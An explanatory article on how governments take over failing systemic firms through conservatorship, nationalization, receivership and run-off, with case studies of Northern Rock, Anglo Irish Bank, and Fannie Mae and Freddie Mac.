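# Conservatorship and nationalization of failing systemic firms

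## What a government does when it takes over a failing firm

Conservatorship and nationalization are two ways for a government to take charge of a failing firm and keep it open. In a conservatorship, a public official runs the firm to preserve it, and its shares continue to exist. In a nationalization, the state becomes the owner of all the shares (full nationalization) or a controlling majority. Governments used both in the 2008 financial crisis, mostly on banks and mortgage companies.

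Most failing firms are neither placed in conservatorship nor nationalized. A restaurant chain that runs out of money goes through bankruptcy, a court process that divides what is left among the people it owes, and its customers can go to other restaurants. Governments intervene when they expect a firm's closure to do much more harm outside the firm than inside it.

### Systemic firms

A systemic firm is one whose sudden closure would seriously damage many others that depend on it. The idea comes from banking. *Ending Too-Big-To-Fail*, from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, traces the danger to a firm's size, complexity and connections with other firms. Regulators who list globally important banks also consider how much business a bank does across borders and whether customers could find a substitute, according to the Congressional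 Research Service, which does research for the U.S. Congress. Substitutes matter a good deal because a large bank whose customers can all switch to another bank within a day may do less damage by closing than a smaller one that handles a type of payment no other bank handles.

When a bank fails, its lenders lose money and may fail themselves. Employers with accounts there cannot pay wages. And if the bank sells its assets in a hurry, the value of similar assets at every other bank falls.

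Officials decide case by case which failures to treat as systemic. *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (Carpenter and Contino, 2023) describes three American banks that collapsed within two months. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures U.S. bank deposits, normally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank and must handle a failure in the way that costs its insurance fund least. For Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, the Treasury Secretary waived the least-cost rule on grounds of systemic risk, and the FDIC guaranteed every deposit. Regulators made no such finding for First Republic, which was bigger than either. Having a ready buyer seems to have mattered more than size, since JPMorgan Chase took over all of First Republic's deposits on the day it closed.

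### Unable to pay, or owing too much

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which 10 is cash and 90 is loans that borrowers will repay over many years. Its debts are 95, of which it owes 70 to depositors and 25 to bondholders and other lenders. The difference of 5 is its equity, which belongs to shareholders.

Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and 5 in equity, and its depositors ask for 15. The bank is illiquid because it cannot pay them, even though it owns more than it owes. A short loan from the central bank would get it through the week. Without one, it has to sell loans to raise the missing 5. If buyers offer half price, it must sell loans worth 10, and it loses 5, which is all its equity.

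Suppose instead that no depositors withdraw their money, but borrowers default and the bank loses 8. Its assets fall to 92 against debts of 95. Its equity is minus 3, so the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. It may go on paying everyone for months, since its creditors rarely all want their money at once. Lending it another 10 does not help, because that adds 10 to both its assets and its debts and leaves the gap of 3. To close the gap, either someone must put in money without adding to the bank's debts, or some of its creditors must take a loss.

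American law lists the two conditions separately. The U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* governs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage firms that the U.S. government placed in conservatorship in September 2008. Their regulator may step in when a firm's assets are less than its obligations, or when the firm will probably be unable to meet its creditors' demands in the normal course of business. It may also step in earlier on other grounds, such as unsafe practices or hidden records. The regulator must appoint a receiver once the shortfall of assets has lasted 60 days or the firm has generally failed to pay its debts for that long.

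Whether a real firm is solvent depends on what its loans are worth, and in a crisis nobody knows. In *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, Frame, Fuster and colleagues (2015) found that both firms were solvent by their published accounts in August 2008, but saw a "compelling case" that they were insolvent in economic terms. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the same firms as having remained solvent through the housing crash.

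### What happens to the insolvent bank

The bank in the earlier example, with 92 of assets and 95 of debts, is short by 3 whatever the government does next. The government's choice determines who pays for the shortfall.

In a liquidation, a liquidator sells the firm's assets and pays creditors in a fixed order. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* (2009) lists the order for American banks. Creditors with collateral are paid out of that collateral. The remaining money goes first to the costs of the process, then to depositors, other ordinary lenders, lenders who agreed to rank below them, and finally shareholders. Suppose a bank owes 70 to depositors and 25 to other lenders, and has assets carried at 92. A hurried sale might bring in 80. Leaving costs aside, and assuming the lenders hold no collateral, depositors get their full 70, the lenders share the remaining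 10, or 40 cents on the dollar, and shareholders get nothing. Depositors lose no money, but they no longer have a bank, and a business that relied on it for credit must find another lender at a time it did not choose.

Receivership is the legal status in which a public official takes over a failed firm to sell or liquidate it, so a bank's liquidation usually takes place in receivership. The receiver can often recover more by keeping the business together. The FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships* explains that the agency tries to sell the operating parts intact when a failed bank is worth more as a working business than as separate assets. Suppose a healthy bank takes over the 70 of deposits together with loans worth 70. That leaves 22 for lenders owed 25, or 88 cents on the dollar, and customers keep their accounts under a new name. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can move the business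 into a temporary "bridge bank", as it did with Silicon Valley Bank, which closed on a Friday in March 2023. Carpenter and Contino recount that depositors had full access to their money on the Monday, and another bank bought the business about two weeks later. The failed bank itself remained in receivership.

A conservator keeps the company operating, so creditors still get paid and customers may notice nothing. But appointing a conservator does not cover the shortfall of 3, so a conservatorship of an insolvent firm usually needs financial backing from the treasury. An earlier law, from 1992, allowed a conservatorship for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but supplied no money for one. Frame and colleagues compare the likely result to letting a distressed firm break the rules in the hope that it recovers.

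Suppose the treasury puts in 8 in exchange for preferred shares, which brings assets back to 100 and equity to 5. The preferred shares carry a liquidation preference of 8, meaning the state must receive 8 before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Since equity is only 5, the ordinary shares are worth nothing on current figures, but they still exist. If the loans later recover by 6, equity rises to 11, of which the state is owed 8 and the old shareholders are left with 3, ignoring dividends. The chance of such a recovery is one reason shareholders in a conservatorship go to court.

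In a full nationalization the state takes all the shares, as Britain did with the mortgage bank Northern Rock in 2008. The old shareholders receive whatever compensation the law allows, which may be nothing. If the state then puts in the same 8, it owns a bank with equity of 5, and the other 3 covers losses that would otherwise have fallen on creditors. Taxpayers gain from any recovery and bear any further loss that the state chooses to cover.

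A majority share purchase leaves the old owners better off. The state again pays in 8, but for newly issued ordinary shares that give it 80 percent of the company. The company's equity is now 5, so the state's stake is worth 4. Of the other 4 it paid, 3 covers the shortfall to creditors and 1 is the value of the 20 percent kept by the old shareholders, who would otherwise have had nothing. Frame and colleagues note that buying common stock in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have bailed out everyone with a claim on the firms, while buying a senior class of shares protects creditors and largely wipes out the existing owners.

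Run-off is a slow closure in which the bank takes no new business and lets its existing contracts end, or sells them when the price is decent. Waiting may bring in close to the full 92, where a fire sale brought 80. Someone has to fund the bank in the meantime, since depositors can leave tomorrow and the loans are repaid over twenty years. Existing borrowers keep their loans, but new borrowers are turned away, and for a systemic firm that can be most of the harm. Lockhart (2008), in *The Appointment of FHFA as Conservator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, told the Senate that without fresh capital the two firms could only have stopped new business and shed assets in a weak market, a prospect he called "disastrous for the mortgage markets".

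### Ownership and control

When a government takes over a failing company, one party can own it while another controls it. The owners hold its shares, which give them a claim on whatever value remains after the debts are paid. Whoever controls the company decides what it does, including whom it lends to, whom it employs and whether it keeps operating. In an ordinary company, the owners also have control because they elect the board.

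Conservatorship gives the state control without ownership. When the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) became conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it took over the powers of their boards and managers. Under the U.S. Code, a conservator also immediately takes over the shareholders' powers. The shares stayed outstanding and their holders still legally owned the firms, but dividends stopped and shareholders could no longer elect directors.

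A government can also own a firm without running it. After 2008 the British state held most of Royal Bank of Scotland but left commercial decisions to the board, an arrangement known as arm's-length ownership. Ministers still had enough votes to intervene. The size of a government's stake doesn't show whether it can keep out of the firm's decisions in practice.

Paying for a rescue does not by itself bring control. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended on the Treasury's money to survive, but the FHFA gave the orders. Frame and colleagues quote Timothy Geithner, Treasury Secretary from 2009, recalling with some amazement how little authority his department had over the two firms. Frame and colleagues also note that nationalization would have given the administration more direct control, but would have put the firms on the government's own balance sheet.

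### Preserving a firm and closing it

An official with full control of a firm may intend to save it or to end it. In the United States, the Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 defines the official's job differently in each case (12 U.S.C. 4617). Congress passed the Act a few weeks before the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and modelled its rules closely on those for failed banks.

Under the U.S. Code, a conservator may take action necessary to make the firm "sound and solvent" and appropriate to carry on its business and preserve its assets and property. A receiver must place the firm in liquidation and "realize upon the assets", which means turning them into money. Appointing a receiver also ends every claim that shareholders and creditors have against the firm's assets, except their right to payment in the receivership.

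The Act permits a conservator to rehabilitate the firm but requires a receiver to liquidate it. A receiver for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac must set up a temporary successor company and wind up that company's affairs within two years, though the regulator can grant up to three one-year extensions. The Act sets no deadline for a conservatorship.

A government can preserve a firm without preserving it for its owners. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac argued that the conservator had in effect begun liquidating the firms when it agreed to give nearly all their net worth to the Treasury. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2021. The firms were still doing business on a huge scale, and the Act lets a conservator rehabilitate a firm in a way that serves the agency, and through it the public, even if that is not best for the firm.

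The legal label also doesn't always show what the government plans to do. The FDIC mostly uses conservatorship to buy time before closing a bank, and Carpenter and Contino cite a count of only two banks resolved in conservatorship between 1934 and 2005. Receivership can interrupt service to customers for barely a weekend, as at Silicon Valley Bank. Understanding how a takeover affects the people who depend on a firm therefore requires asking separately whether the company survives and whether its service continues.

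A government exits, or gives up control, by selling the firm, releasing it from conservatorship or closing it. For national banks, the U.S. Code's *Termination of conservatorship* lets the official in charge allow a bank to resume business once that is safe and in the public interest, or end the conservatorship through a sale, merger or liquidation. The table gives the intended exit for each form of state control.

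| Form | Who owns the firm | Who decides | Does service continue? | How it is meant to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | Old shareholders, last in line for payment | Liquidator or receiver | No | Assets sold, creditors paid as far as the money goes |
| Receivership | Old shareholders keep only a claim to payment | Receiver | Only through a buyer or a temporary successor | Sale or liquidation |
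| Conservatorship | Existing shareholders | Conservator | Yes | Release, sale or receivership |
| Full nationalization | The state | Ministers, or a board they appoint | Usually | Sale or closure |
| Majority share purchase | The state, with a private minority | The board, unless ministers use their votes | Yes | Sale of the state's shares |
| Run-off | Whoever owned it when run-off began | The owner's managers, or a public official | For existing contracts only | The last contract ends or finds a buyer |

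## Full nationalization: Northern Rock, and owning a bank in order to close it

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank in Newcastle upon Tyne, England. The British government nationalized it in February 2008, five months after depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their money. The government sold the last of the bank's loans in 2021. For most of the years in between, it owned the bank's mortgages in order to wind them down slowly.

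### A bank that borrowed from markets

By 2007 Northern Rock was the fifth largest mortgage lender in Britain, with assets of more than £100 billion. It had grown quickly by charging borrowers little, which it could do because it raised money cheaply. According to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending auditor, more than 70 percent of the bank's funding came from wholesale markets, meaning other banks and large investors, rather than from savers. The average for British banks was around 50 percent.

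Some of this money was short-term borrowing that the bank kept renewing. The rest came largely from securitization. Every three months or so, Northern Rock sold a batch of mortgages to a separate company, which paid for them by issuing bonds and used the borrowers' repayments to pay the bondholders. The bank then lent the proceeds to new borrowers, and it could repeat the process as long as investors kept buying the bonds.

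In August 2007, bad debts in the American mortgage market made banks wary of lending to each other. Northern Rock had planned to securitize about £4 billion of mortgages that autumn, but the underwriter pulled out. Northern Rock then asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan. The BBC reported the request on September 13, and over the next four days depositors withdrew £4.6 billion, a fifth of its retail deposits. On September 17 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, announced that the Treasury would guarantee existing deposits.

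The queues disappeared, but money kept leaving the bank less visibly, and the state had to keep replacing it. *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruling that ended the shareholders' main challenge, puts state support at the end of 2007 at about £27 billion in loans and £29 billion in guarantees. Northern Rock's assets still exceeded its liabilities on paper, but it was illiquid. Its shareholders later had a lot of money at stake in whether it was also insolvent.

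### Why the government did not close it at once

When the Treasury compared its options in late September 2007, Britain had no special procedure for failed banks. Without support, Northern Rock would have gone into administration, the same insolvency process as any other company, and depositors would have waited months for their money. Goldman Sachs, the Treasury's financial adviser, estimated that taxpayers would lose between £2 billion and £10 billion.

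A slower closure with continued state support looked much cheaper, with a loss of between zero and £2.5 billion. The main obstacle was that Northern Rock closed accounts by hand. The National Audit Office reports the bank's estimate that repaying everyone would take up to 10 to 12 weeks, with errors in as many as a quarter of cases. Customers who heard that the bank was closing would probably not have waited their turn. The bank started building an automated system, which was ready in January 2008.

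Nationalization was not available either, since no law allowed it. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the bank regulator, had rehearsed a bank failure in 2004 and found that nobody had worked out how to handle one. The Treasury did not treat the gap as urgent while the economy was doing well. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) quotes Edward Leigh, chair of the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, as saying the run had caught the Treasury "flat-footed".

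### Five months looking for a buyer

Ministers preferred a private sale. Lloyds TSB, a large British bank, had been interested before the run, but only if the Bank of England lent it £20 billion to £30 billion for two years at the official interest rate. The authorities refused because they thought such a loan would give one bank an unfair subsidy. Lloyds TSB left the talks on the day Darling announced the guarantee.

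Northern Rock's board then ran its own sale, and the Treasury mostly stood back. The Treasury's lawyers had warned that if officials directed the process, creditors might sue it as a "shadow director", someone who runs a company without sitting on its board. So the state was risking tens of billions of pounds on a firm it did not control. Northern Rock kept selling its riskiest product, a mortgage called Together that let people borrow up to 125 percent of their home's value. It lent £1.8 billion this way between September 2007 and February 2008, although it had promised about £1 billion of that before the run.

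Fourteen possible buyers came forward in October. In November, press reports that the sale was in trouble set off another wave of withdrawals, totaling more than £1 billion in a week. Partly to stop the withdrawals, Northern Rock named a consortium led by the Virgin group as its favored bidder, but Virgin's banks would not commit the money. In January 2008 the Treasury offered to guarantee up to £27 billion of bonds, whose proceeds would repay the Bank of England and leave a buyer with much less to finance. Even then, only two detailed bids arrived, one from Virgin and one from Northern Rock's own managers.

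Goldman Sachs estimated each bid's cost to the public, after subtracting fees and the state's share of any later sale, and compared it with that of three years of state ownership. The figures below are in billions of pounds.

| Scenario | Virgin | Northern Rock's managers | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession like the early 1990s | 2.80 | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| House prices fall 5 percent in 2008 | 2.21 | 1.92 | 1.27 |
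| House prices hold steady | 2.13 | 1.80 | 0.45 |

The government refused both bids because taxpayers would have carried most of the risk and received little of the gain. Virgin's offer would have given taxpayers at most £80 million from a later sale. The managers' offer might have given them £230 million to £360 million out of more than £2.5 billion.

The estimates are less favorable to nationalization than the decision suggests. Public ownership was cheapest in the middle case only because Goldman Sachs assumed that the state could sell the bank for £1.24 billion after three years. In the recession case the managers' bid was cheaper, and the recession that followed was worse for the bank than that case assumed. Goldman Sachs declined to show the auditors its detailed calculations, and the Treasury did not have them.

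Still, it seems unlikely that either bid would have survived 2008. The bidders offered between £0.7 billion and £1.25 billion of new equity, and within a year the FSA thought the bank needed £4.5 billion to £6 billion. A private owner would probably have needed more help from the Treasury by the autumn. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the spending committee after Leigh, thought the real mistake was the delay in nationalizing, which she said in UK Parliament's *Committee publishes findings on the creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) had made a loss difficult to avoid.

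### The Act, and the word "temporary"

Darling announced the nationalization on Sunday, February 17, 2008, before markets opened. In his *Statement By The UK Chancellor Of The Exchequer* (2008), he cited Goldman Sachs's view that "a temporary period of public ownership" would protect taxpayers better than the bids. Lord Davies of Oldham, who took the bill through the House of Lords, used almost the same phrase three days later (Hansard, *Banking (Special Provisions) Bill*). In a news story archived by News Sniffer, Darling said that "the long-term ownership of this bank must lie in the private sector", and that its value would grow as and when markets improved. This tied the exit to market conditions without setting a date.

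The Banking (Special Provisions) Act became law on February 21, and Northern Rock's shares passed to the Treasury at the start of the next day. The Act let the Treasury take the shares or property of any British bank or building society to prevent a serious threat to financial stability, or to protect the public interest where it had already given support to prevent one. Its main powers lasted one year. Darling told the Commons that the government had "no intention at present" of using them on another institution, according to UK Parliament's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* (2008). Seven months later the Treasury used them on Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender.

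### Why shareholders received nothing

Just before nationalization, Northern Rock's shares were trading at 90 pence, a price that valued the company at about £379 million. Its owners included some 150,000 small shareholders, many of them former savers or employees. The two largest shareholders were investment funds, SRM and RAB, which had bought their shares after the run began.

The Act required the Treasury to set up a compensation scheme, with an independent valuer to decide what the shares had been worth. Under the Act, the valuer had to assume that the state had withdrawn all its financial support and would provide no more, beyond the ordinary facilities open to any bank. A Treasury order added the assumptions that the bank was unable to continue in business and was already in administration.

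The value of the shares depended heavily on what "withdrawn" meant. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, including 25 owed to the central bank. If it could repay the central bank with assets worth 25 on its books, it would have assets of 75 and debts of 70, and its shares would still be worth 5. If it had to raise the 25 in cash by quickly selling assets at 80 percent of their book value, it would have to sell assets with a book value of 31.25. That would leave assets of 68.75 against debts of 70, and the shares would be worth nothing.

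The valuer, an accountant called Andrew Caldwell, took the second approach. He assumed that Northern Rock had repaid the whole loan, about £25 billion, by selling assets just before nationalization, and in 2010 he valued the shares at zero. More than 440 former shareholders challenged the valuation at a tribunal. Harbinger, an investment firm with an interest in the bank's preference shares, argued for the book-value reading or, failing that, for assuming that the Bank of England had demanded its money but not yet received it. Either approach would have left the shares with substantial value. In *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011), the Upper Tribunal upheld both Caldwell's reading of the law and his valuation.

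In a separate challenge, shareholders argued that the assumptions themselves breached the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. They said the assumptions made a zero valuation inevitable. They accepted that the state had saved the bank, but argued that someone who rescues another person's property earns a reward and does not get to keep the property. The state was already charging fees and a high rate of interest, and it expected its loans back. The shareholders also blamed the Bank of England for acting too slowly in August 2007 and the FSA for weak supervision. They pointed out that a year later the government had rescued two bigger banks, Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, in ways that left their shareholders with something.

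The government argued that Northern Rock would have collapsed without the loans, so public money had created any value left in the shares in February 2008. Last-resort lending exists to protect the financial system, and the state had no duty to shareholders to provide it. Paying shareholders for the value it created would also have encouraged other banks to take risks in the expectation of a rescue, a problem known as moral hazard.

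The English courts sided with the government in 2009, and the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible in July 2012. It applied a lenient test, asking whether Parliament's choice was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The judges held that the valuer had been free to count the bank's assets, and that the shareholders had not shown that regulators caused the crisis. They agreed with the government on moral hazard. Their reasons do not address the comparison with Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, which seems to be the shareholders' fairness argument and the hardest to answer. Five years later, Dennis Grainger, who gave the case its name, told fellow shareholders that he was still campaigning (Grainger, 2017, *Dennis Grainger update on Northern Rock Small Shareholder Compensation Fight*).

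### From shrinking the bank to lending again

The first plan under state ownership was to make Northern Rock smaller. According to the National Audit Office, assets were to fall from £109 billion in 2007 to £51 billion in 2011, and new lending from £30 billion a year to about £5 billion. The bank would encourage customers to move their mortgages to other lenders, and would use the money to repay the state by about mid-2010. After the guarantees ended in 2011, it would grow modestly and return to private hands.

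Northern Rock repaid its debt faster than planned, paying back £11.3 billion by the end of 2008 against a target of £8.3 billion. But it did so by encouraging customers to move their mortgages to other lenders, and the customers who could easily move were the safest ones. By December 2008, Together mortgages made up about 30 percent of its loans and 75 percent of its repossessions.

The plan had also assumed that house prices would fall by 5 percent and then stay level. They fell 13.5 percent by the end of 2008, and the bank lost £1.4 billion that year. That July, its managers asked the Treasury for £3 billion of new capital.

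The Treasury looked at closure again. The National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) reports an estimate that immediate closure would lose £5 billion, while a sale in three or four years might bring anything from a £1 billion profit to a £1.6 billion loss. As the market worsened, selling the whole bank stopped looking realistic, which left the Treasury two options. It could sell the deposits and branches and run off everything else, at an estimated cost of £1.7 billion, or split off a small healthy bank for later sale and run off the rest, at an estimated cost of £1.8 billion.

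The two options differed little in cost, so the government based its decision on the wider economy. Mortgage lending across Britain had collapsed, and the Bank of England did not want Northern Rock to leave the market altogether. In February 2009 Darling reversed the policy of shrinking the bank, which had spent a year persuading borrowers to leave, and announced up to £14 billion of new lending over two years.

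The reversal shows how full ownership let ministers change the bank's purpose without needing other shareholders' consent, and on thin evidence. The plan came from Northern Rock's managers, who favored the split, and it assumed losses of only 0.02 percent on new mortgages. The Treasury's advisers flagged this and other weak points, but the Treasury never fully reassessed the decision, even as the split was delayed from July to the end of 2009.

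### The part that was sold

On January 1, 2010, the government split the bank in two. Northern Rock plc, the new bank, received £21 billion of deposits, £10 billion of the best mortgages and £11 billion in cash, and the Treasury bought £1.4 billion of new shares in it. Northern Rock (Asset Management), or NRAM, kept about £54 billion of mortgages and a £23 billion debt to the Treasury. It could not make new loans.

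The European Commission, which polices government subsidies to companies in the European Union, had approved the arrangement on conditions. The most important was that the Treasury sell at least half of Northern Rock plc by the end of 2013.

The new bank lent less than ministers wanted, £9.1 billion in two years against a target of £15 billion. After repayments by its own customers, its net lending was £3.7 billion. Borrowers at NRAM were paying off their mortgages at the same time, so the two halves of Northern Rock together took £5.6 billion out of the mortgage market. The new bank also lost money, because it paid high rates to attract savers while much of its cash earned 0.5 percent at the Bank of England.

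NRAM, the half of Northern Rock being wound down, made underlying profits of £1 billion over the same two years. Low interest rates hurt the new bank but helped NRAM's borrowers keep up their payments.

UK Financial Investments, the company that managed the Treasury's bank holdings, concluded in 2011 that waiting would only add to the losses. Its adviser approached 52 possible buyers, and two made bids. Virgin Money, part of the group whose offer the government had refused in 2008, bought the bank on January 1, 2012. It paid £747 million at once, and later payments brought the estimated value to between £863 million and £977 million. It funded part of the first payment with a £253 million short-term loan, which it repaid with cash from Northern Rock.

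The Treasury lost about £480 million of the £1.4 billion it had put in, roughly half while it owned the bank and half at the sale. The National Audit Office judged the sale the best option left. The bank sold for 80 to 90 percent of its book value, while investors valued large British banks at around half of theirs.

### Running off the rest

In October 2010 the government put NRAM under a new state-owned holding company, UK Asset Resolution, together with what remained of Bradford & Bingley. The Treasury had nationalized that lender in September 2008 and immediately transferred its branches and deposits to Abbey National. The two mortgage books started with a combined balance sheet of nearly £116 billion, according to the Treasury's *Government completes final £5 billion sale of Bradford & Bingley plc* (2021).

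Running off a mortgage book mostly means collecting payments. UK Asset Resolution pursued arrears, used the money it collected to repay the Treasury, and sold blocks of loans when the price was acceptable. Public Finance's *Northern Rock asset sale "value for money", finds auditor* (2016) reported that the largest sale, of £13.3 billion of former Northern Rock loans, closed in November 2015. The buyer was a group led by the American investment firm Cerberus. UK Government Investments' *UK Asset Resolution announces £4.9 billion sale of NRAM* reported that a later sale for £4.9 billion covered the last of the Treasury's loans.

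The method depended on the state's patience and credit. UK Asset Resolution's *Annual Report & Accounts* (2021) acknowledges that the two businesses would not have made profits without funding at low or zero cost. The Treasury's guarantees stayed in place until 2020, when the last outside creditors were repaid.

Borrowers bore some of the cost too. Under the terms agreed with the European Commission, the company could not offer anyone a new mortgage deal. Customers whose fixed rates ended could look for another lender, and the company waived its exit charges. Those whom no other lender would accept had to stay with the company.

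In February 2021 the government agreed the final sale to Citibank and the investment firm Davidson Kempner. The sale was completed on October 29, 2021 and raised £5.2 billion, according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2021). The "temporary period" had lasted thirteen years and eight months. UK Asset Resolution stayed in state hands, with no employees, to manage pensions and other remaining obligations.

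Taxpayers came out with a gain only if one excludes the cost of the government's own borrowing. UK Asset Resolution describes the taxpayer as "fully repaid", which is true of the loans. A table by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, *Major balance sheet interventions* (2023), covers both mortgage lenders. The state paid out £44.1 billion and received £57.3 billion in repayments, interest and fees, a cash surplus of £13.2 billion. Another £0.5 billion of value remained. But financing the rescue cost £15.6 billion, which leaves a loss of £1.9 billion.

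That loss is small relative to the sum, and well below the £5 billion loss that the Treasury expected from closing Northern Rock alone in 2008. It also weakens the shareholders' claim that the state would profit at their expense, though the figures combine Northern Rock with Bradford & Bingley.

### Anglo Irish Bank

Ireland went further and put a bank it owned into liquidation. Anglo Irish Bank had lent heavily to property developers, and the Irish government nationalized it in January 2009, four months after guaranteeing most of the debts of the country's main banks. To cover the bank's losses, the state eventually put in about €29 billion, mostly as promissory notes, which are written promises to pay in installments over many years.

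At first the government meant to keep Anglo Irish in business. In 2010 the bank's managers proposed splitting off a healthy lending bank, much as Britain had done with Northern Rock, but ministers rejected the proposal and chose to wind Anglo Irish down. In early 2011 it transferred most of its deposits to Allied Irish Banks. It then absorbed Irish Nationwide, a failed building society, and took the name Irish Bank Resolution Corporation. The plan agreed with the European Commission allowed about ten years for the wind-down.

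The liquidation came much sooner. On the night of February 6, 2013, after news of the plan leaked, the government rushed a liquidation bill through parliament. The president signed it the next morning, and liquidators from the accounting firm KPMG took over.

A sudden closure in 2009 would have hit depositors across the country and triggered the state's guarantee. By 2013 most of the depositors had moved to other banks and most of the bondholders had been paid. Ireland's central bank was the largest remaining creditor, having lent the company around €40 billion, secured largely on the promissory notes. The central bank would need other assets to hold once the company was liquidated, so the government replaced the notes with €25 billion of long-term bonds, the first due in 2038. The European Central Bank let the exchange go ahead.

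The last requirement was a law to stop creditors from delaying the closure in court. The 2013 Act let the finance minister appoint liquidators directly and halted lawsuits against the company. The government could liquidate the company overnight because it had spent four years moving or paying almost everyone the liquidation would have harmed. The liquidators still took years to sell the remaining loans.

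## Conservatorship: the 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. In September 2008 their regulator, the FHFA, put both into conservatorship, and the Treasury promised each up to $100 billion to keep it solvent. Britain had nationalized Northern Rock seven months earlier by taking all its shares. American officials took control of two far larger firms but left the shares with their owners. The FHFA was still running both firms as conservator seventeen years later.

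### What the two firms do

Congress created both firms to keep money flowing into home loans, but neither may lend to a household. They buy loans that banks and mortgage companies have already made. The loans must be below a size limit, and the borrower must have put down at least 20 percent of the price or have equivalent private insurance.

Suppose a bank lends a family $200,000 and sells the loan to Fannie Mae. The bank can now lend that money again. Fannie Mae pools the loan with many similar ones and issues a security that pays investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. If the family stops paying, Fannie Mae pays the investors what the family owed them. In return for this guarantee, it keeps a small part of the interest, called the guarantee fee.

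The firms also borrowed to buy and hold mortgages and mortgage securities. This was profitable because they could borrow very cheaply. Investors believed the government would not let the two firms default, even though the securities carried a statement that the government did not back them. Frame and colleagues cite estimates that this belief lowered the firms' borrowing costs by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Some of the saving reached home buyers.

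### Thin capital and a lot of mortgages

The law required the firms to hold capital equal to only 2.5 percent of the assets on their own books and 0.45 percent of the mortgages they guaranteed for others. On a $200,000 loan, the guarantee requirement came to $900. Leaving fees aside, if one borrower in a hundred defaulted and Fannie Mae lost 45 percent of each of those loans, the losses would use up all the capital behind the pool. House prices had been stable or rising for so long that few people worried about this.

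By the end of June 2008 the firms together had about $54 billion of capital, roughly 1 percent of their mortgage exposure. They had lost $14.2 billion over the previous four quarters but kept growing, adding more than $600 billion of mortgage exposure as private competitors pulled out and the regulator relaxed its limits.

When the conservatorships began, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home mortgage debt. Banks, insurers and brokers owned much of the firms' debt and securities and used them as collateral for short-term loans. Foreign governments and central banks held almost $1 trillion of them. According to Henry Paulson's memoir, cited by Frame and colleagues, Russian officials suggested to China that the two countries sell their holdings together to force the US government to rescue the firms. Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, learned of this at the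 2008 Beijing Olympics.

New borrowers depended on the firms too. Private companies had almost stopped turning mortgages into securities in the summer of 2007. In his testimony *The Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2008), Lockhart, the FHFA's director, said the firms' share of new mortgages was 76 percent in the first half of 2008. If the firms had stopped buying mortgages, many households could not have bought a home or refinanced at a lower interest rate.

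### A rescue power that did not calm investors

In July 2008 Paulson asked Congress for authority to put unlimited money into the two firms. He compared this authority to a bazooka, which he might not have to take out if people knew he had it. Congress agreed within weeks, but the firms' share prices kept falling.

Swagel (2009), an economist who worked at the Treasury during the crisis, recalls that Paulson then wanted to know whether the firms were solvent. The Treasury brought in the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which reported in August that both looked deeply insolvent and that Freddie Mac was worse off.

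The published accounts looked better partly because both firms counted large deferred tax assets, which are reductions in future tax bills. These have little value to a firm that does not expect taxable profits soon. Leaving them out cuts Fannie Mae's net worth in June 2008 from $41.2 billion to $20.6 billion, and Freddie Mac's from $12.9 billion to minus $5.5 billion. Even those figures may have been too high, because there is evidence that the firms had set aside too little for future defaults.

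Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also running short of ways to borrow. Lockhart testified that they had $89 billion of long-term debt falling due in the second half of the year, and that central banks had begun selling their securities. Both firms told the government that they could not raise capital without Treasury money.

### Why officials chose conservatorship

Paulson refused to put Treasury money into the firms while leaving their managers in charge. In his announcement of September 7, *Statement by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr*, he called conservatorship "the only form" in which he would commit taxpayers' money. The Treasury could instead have tried to calm investors by buying the firms' securities, but there were about $5 trillion of them, and buying them would not have made the firms fit to guarantee new loans.

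Full nationalization had little support inside the Bush administration, which disliked anything that looked like open-ended government involvement. Some officials also feared that rating agencies would downgrade U.S. government debt if the firms' liabilities went on the government's balance sheet. According to Swagel, the Treasury's economists thought the accounting mattered little. They believed the government had been backing these debts all along and that the firms had assets of about the same size.

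Receivership was harder to dismiss, since Congress had given the regulator this power only weeks before. A receiver would have moved the healthy assets into a temporary successor company and left the rest behind. Swagel writes that the Treasury ruled this out because it meant winding down the firms' own mortgage holdings, just when their purchases were helping to keep home loans available.

Frame and colleagues give further reasons for choosing conservatorship over receivership. Nobody knew how far house prices would fall, so a successor set up in 2008 might have failed as well. The firms also had large derivative contracts to protect against changes in interest rates. A receiver would have had one business day to decide which contracts to transfer, and the other parties might then have been able to cancel. Appointing a conservator did not give them that right.

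The availability of public money mattered at least as much as these points. Frame and colleagues think that without it, receivership would probably have been the better way to stabilize the mortgage market, though some of the firms' lenders would likely have taken losses. With Treasury money, officials could also have protected those lenders in a receivership by funding the successor company. So the case for conservatorship was mostly that it was less risky in the middle of a crisis and still allowed a future administration to appoint a receiver.

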